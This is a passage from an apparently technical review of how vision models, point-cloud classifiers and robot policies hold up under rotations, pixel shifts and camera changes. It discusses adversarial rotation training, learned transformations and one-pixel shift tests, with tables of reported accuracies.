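A point cloud describes a shape as a list of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. To rotate the shape, software multiplies every point by a rotation matrix. There is no pixel grid, so the rotation causes no blur and no empty corners, and turning the shape back restores the original. (A real scanner misses the far side of an object, but the shapes in these tests came from complete computer models.)

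Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, trained point-cloud classifiers on bad rotations around all three axes, with no limit on the angle. A small turn by an angle φ around the vertical axis moves a point by −yφ in the x direction and xφ in the y direction. The slope of the loss is therefore

∂L/∂φ = Σ ( −y · ∂L/∂x + x · ∂L/∂y )

with the sum running over all points. The attack starts from a random rotation, computes this slope for each of the three axes, and turns the shape by a fixed step around the axis with the steepest slope. It repeats this up to ten times. Turning around one axis at a time found higher losses than turning around all three at once.

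Training directly on these rotated shapes led to overfitting, because the attack produces a narrow set of rotations that the network can memorize. ART-Point therefore stores the angles it finds in a pool for each class, and training applies a random rotation from that pool to each shape. As with VIAT's sofas, a rotation that fools the network on one bench often fools it on others. The pool comes from attacking three trained networks beforehand, so training needs no search. This saves time, but the pool can't adapt to weaknesses that appear during training, whereas worst-of-k training always tests the current network.

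The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of shapes in 40 classes, for three standard networks.

| Network | Training | Unrotated | Random rotation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random rotations | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++ | Random rotations | 82.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| PointNet++ | ART-Point | 88.6% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| DGCNN | Random rotations | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
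| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The last column can't show worst-case accuracy for the ART-Point networks, because all three are more accurate under the attack than under random rotations. In a separate test, the attack had a success rate of 12.8% against the PointNet trained with ART-Point. If that is a share of its correct predictions, its accuracy under attack should be about 75%, not the 85.6% in the table. The table may therefore use a weaker version of the attack.

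The gains under random rotations are more trustworthy, and most of them take very little search. PointNet scored 74.4% when trained on random rotations, 81.5% with one gradient step and 84.3% with ten. Yang and colleagues had similarly found that a few tiny gradient steps from a random start made training on images much more effective. Gradients also seem more useful for finding rotations that raise the loss for point clouds than for photographs. The average loss was 5.1 for random rotations and 13.5 after ten gradient steps.

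Point clouds also suit equivariant networks, because without a grid, a network can be exactly equivariant to every rotation. An equivariant version of DGCNN scored 90.2% whether the shapes were unrotated, randomly rotated or rotated by the attack. This is only slightly below ART-Point's 90.5% under random rotations, and its accuracy should be the same for the worst rotation. The equivariant network therefore seems the better choice for users who need worst-case robustness.

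### Transformations learned from data

Unlike rotations, many changes to a picture have no formula. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) keeps the min-max objective but replaces T with any function G(x, δ) that changes a picture x according to parameters δ. G can be a rotation or a network trained to make the change.

For example, an image-translation network learns how snow looks from pictures of traffic signs in clear weather and pictures of other signs in snow. The two sets don't need to show the same signs. The network separates the content of a picture from its conditions, which it encodes in δ, typically eight numbers. Changing δ changes the amount of snow.

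Robey and colleagues use G to train classifiers in three ways: with the worst of k random draws of δ, with a δ found by gradient ascent, or with all k random draws. In one experiment, they trained G on clear pictures and pictures of moderate snow, then tested the classifiers on pictures of the heaviest snow. Worst-of-10 training reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training that also used labelled pictures of moderate snow.

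Selecting the worst of k draws added little. In seven tests on three datasets, worst-of-k training and training on unselected draws differed by at most 2.5 points, and neither was consistently better. This may be because the published pseudocode keeps the draw with the highest total loss over the whole batch, instead of the worst version of each image. In a large batch, these totals hardly differ between draws, so the method is close to random augmentation.

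The experiments cover changes in weather, lighting and colour, none of which moves image content. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also describes the method. VIAT is the closest spatial counterpart, since it uses a NeRF, which, like this method's transformations, is learned from images.

If G is wrong, the network becomes robust to the wrong changes. Training leaves out any conditions that G can't produce, and the loss on G's pictures can be low even when these conditions are missing. G may also damage a picture without changing its label, for example by closing the gaps in a 3 so that it looks like an 8. A worst-case search makes this problem worse because it selects pictures with a high loss, which ruined pictures tend to have. Random draws include them only as often as G produces them. Robey and colleagues conclude that better models of the variation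 give more robustness. Ruan and colleagues see a similar risk in the gap between real objects and their renders, and cite it as a reason to train on a distribution of viewpoints instead of a single one.

### Pretrained models and one-pixel shifts

Large pretrained models were trained on far more pictures than the networks in most of these experiments, so they might tolerate small movements without special training. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed, imperceptible change fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer models with shifts like those caused by turning a camera slightly. They took a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture and moved it so that one column of pixels left the crop and a new one entered. This avoids black borders and the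 wraparound of cyclic shifts.

They measured how often a random shift leaves the predicted label unchanged, an average-case test. They also measured the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed shift, a worst-case test. Both test whether the predicted label changes, regardless of whether it was correct.

| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
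|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 96.33% | 85.65% |
| open-CLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.57% | 87.67% |

The first two models were trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Open-CLIP was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2 on a very large set of unlabelled images. AFC is a smaller network whose architecture makes it invariant to cyclic shifts.

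Only 4% of random 9-pixel shifts change DINOv2's label, but the worst-case shift changes the label for 16% of images. DINOv2 does no better than ConvNeXt-L, despite its much larger training set. Open-CLIP does no better than ResNet-50, although this comparison is less fair because Open-CLIP's labels came from a nearest-neighbour search instead of a trained final layer.

Shifman and Weiss emphasize the more alarming finding that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the features for about 40% of images. They counted a change when the shift gave an image a different nearest neighbour among 1,300 pictures from the same class. Several of these pictures may be almost equally near, so a tiny change in the features can change which one is nearest. For most uses, it is better to measure how often the predicted label changes.

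They also propose a remedy without any training. The software gives every smaller crop of the picture a score, using a fixed formula, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still in the picture and still wins. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that an attacker can change the output by shifts of up to Δ pixels is at most

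1 − ( (n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ) )²

where n is the width of the picture and k the width of the crop. For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 9%. With DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed only 1.3% of labels, down from 6.5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method covers whole-pixel shifts only, so it doesn't help with rotations.

### Robots with moved cameras

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build these models on vision-language models pretrained on internet data. Moving the camera changes the image but not the task, so the robot should still make the same movement.

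Pretrained models that control robots often perform much worse when the camera changes. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in which such changes cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. *G³VLA* (2026) gives a model additional geometric information and trains it on 16 camera positions in simulation. This raised the success rate by 3.0 percentage points at those positions and by 6.4 at eight new ones.

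*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also uses a consistency penalty, which penalizes a model for predicting different movements from different views of the same scene. Training with the penalty worked better than training on the same data without it, even for camera positions absent from the training pairs.

Training for invariance can't fix some failures, such as those where the camera can't see an object. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a model that is trained on preset camera positions but works even with a hand-held camera. Its remaining failures come mainly from objects at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the robot blocking its own view.

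Success rates averaged over camera positions also don't show how a robot performs at the worst one.

### Larger models still gain from the search

Ruan and colleagues also tested 40 pretrained classifiers on 100,000 renders from bad viewpoints. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, and transformers did better than convolutional networks. The best of the 40, a large transformer, reached 29.4% accuracy, while the ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT reached 75.5%.

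That comparison is biased in VIAT's favor. The test set contains images of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes. These are apparently the same objects that VIAT used, so its network had probably trained on 900 of them. The network had also trained on only those 100 classes, whereas standard ImageNet models choose among 1,000.

The earlier table is fairer because it uses new objects. Compared with training on random viewpoints, VIAT's search removed 39% of ResNet-50's remaining errors and 48% of ViT-B/16's, so the stronger network gained at least as much in proportion. ViT-B/16 gained fewer points, 16 against 26, but it had fewer errors to remove, so the smaller gain doesn't show that better models need the search less.

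These results come from two networks and 100 test objects, too few to establish a general rule, and neither network is large by current standards. Together with the one-pixel tests, though, they suggest that scale reduces failures but doesn't replace worst-case training. Researchers also still add special training to large models. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), for example, fine-tunes vision-language models to make their features less dependent on viewpoint. Evidence is most limited for rotations within the picture, because Shifman and Weiss tested open-CLIP and DINOv2 only on shifts.
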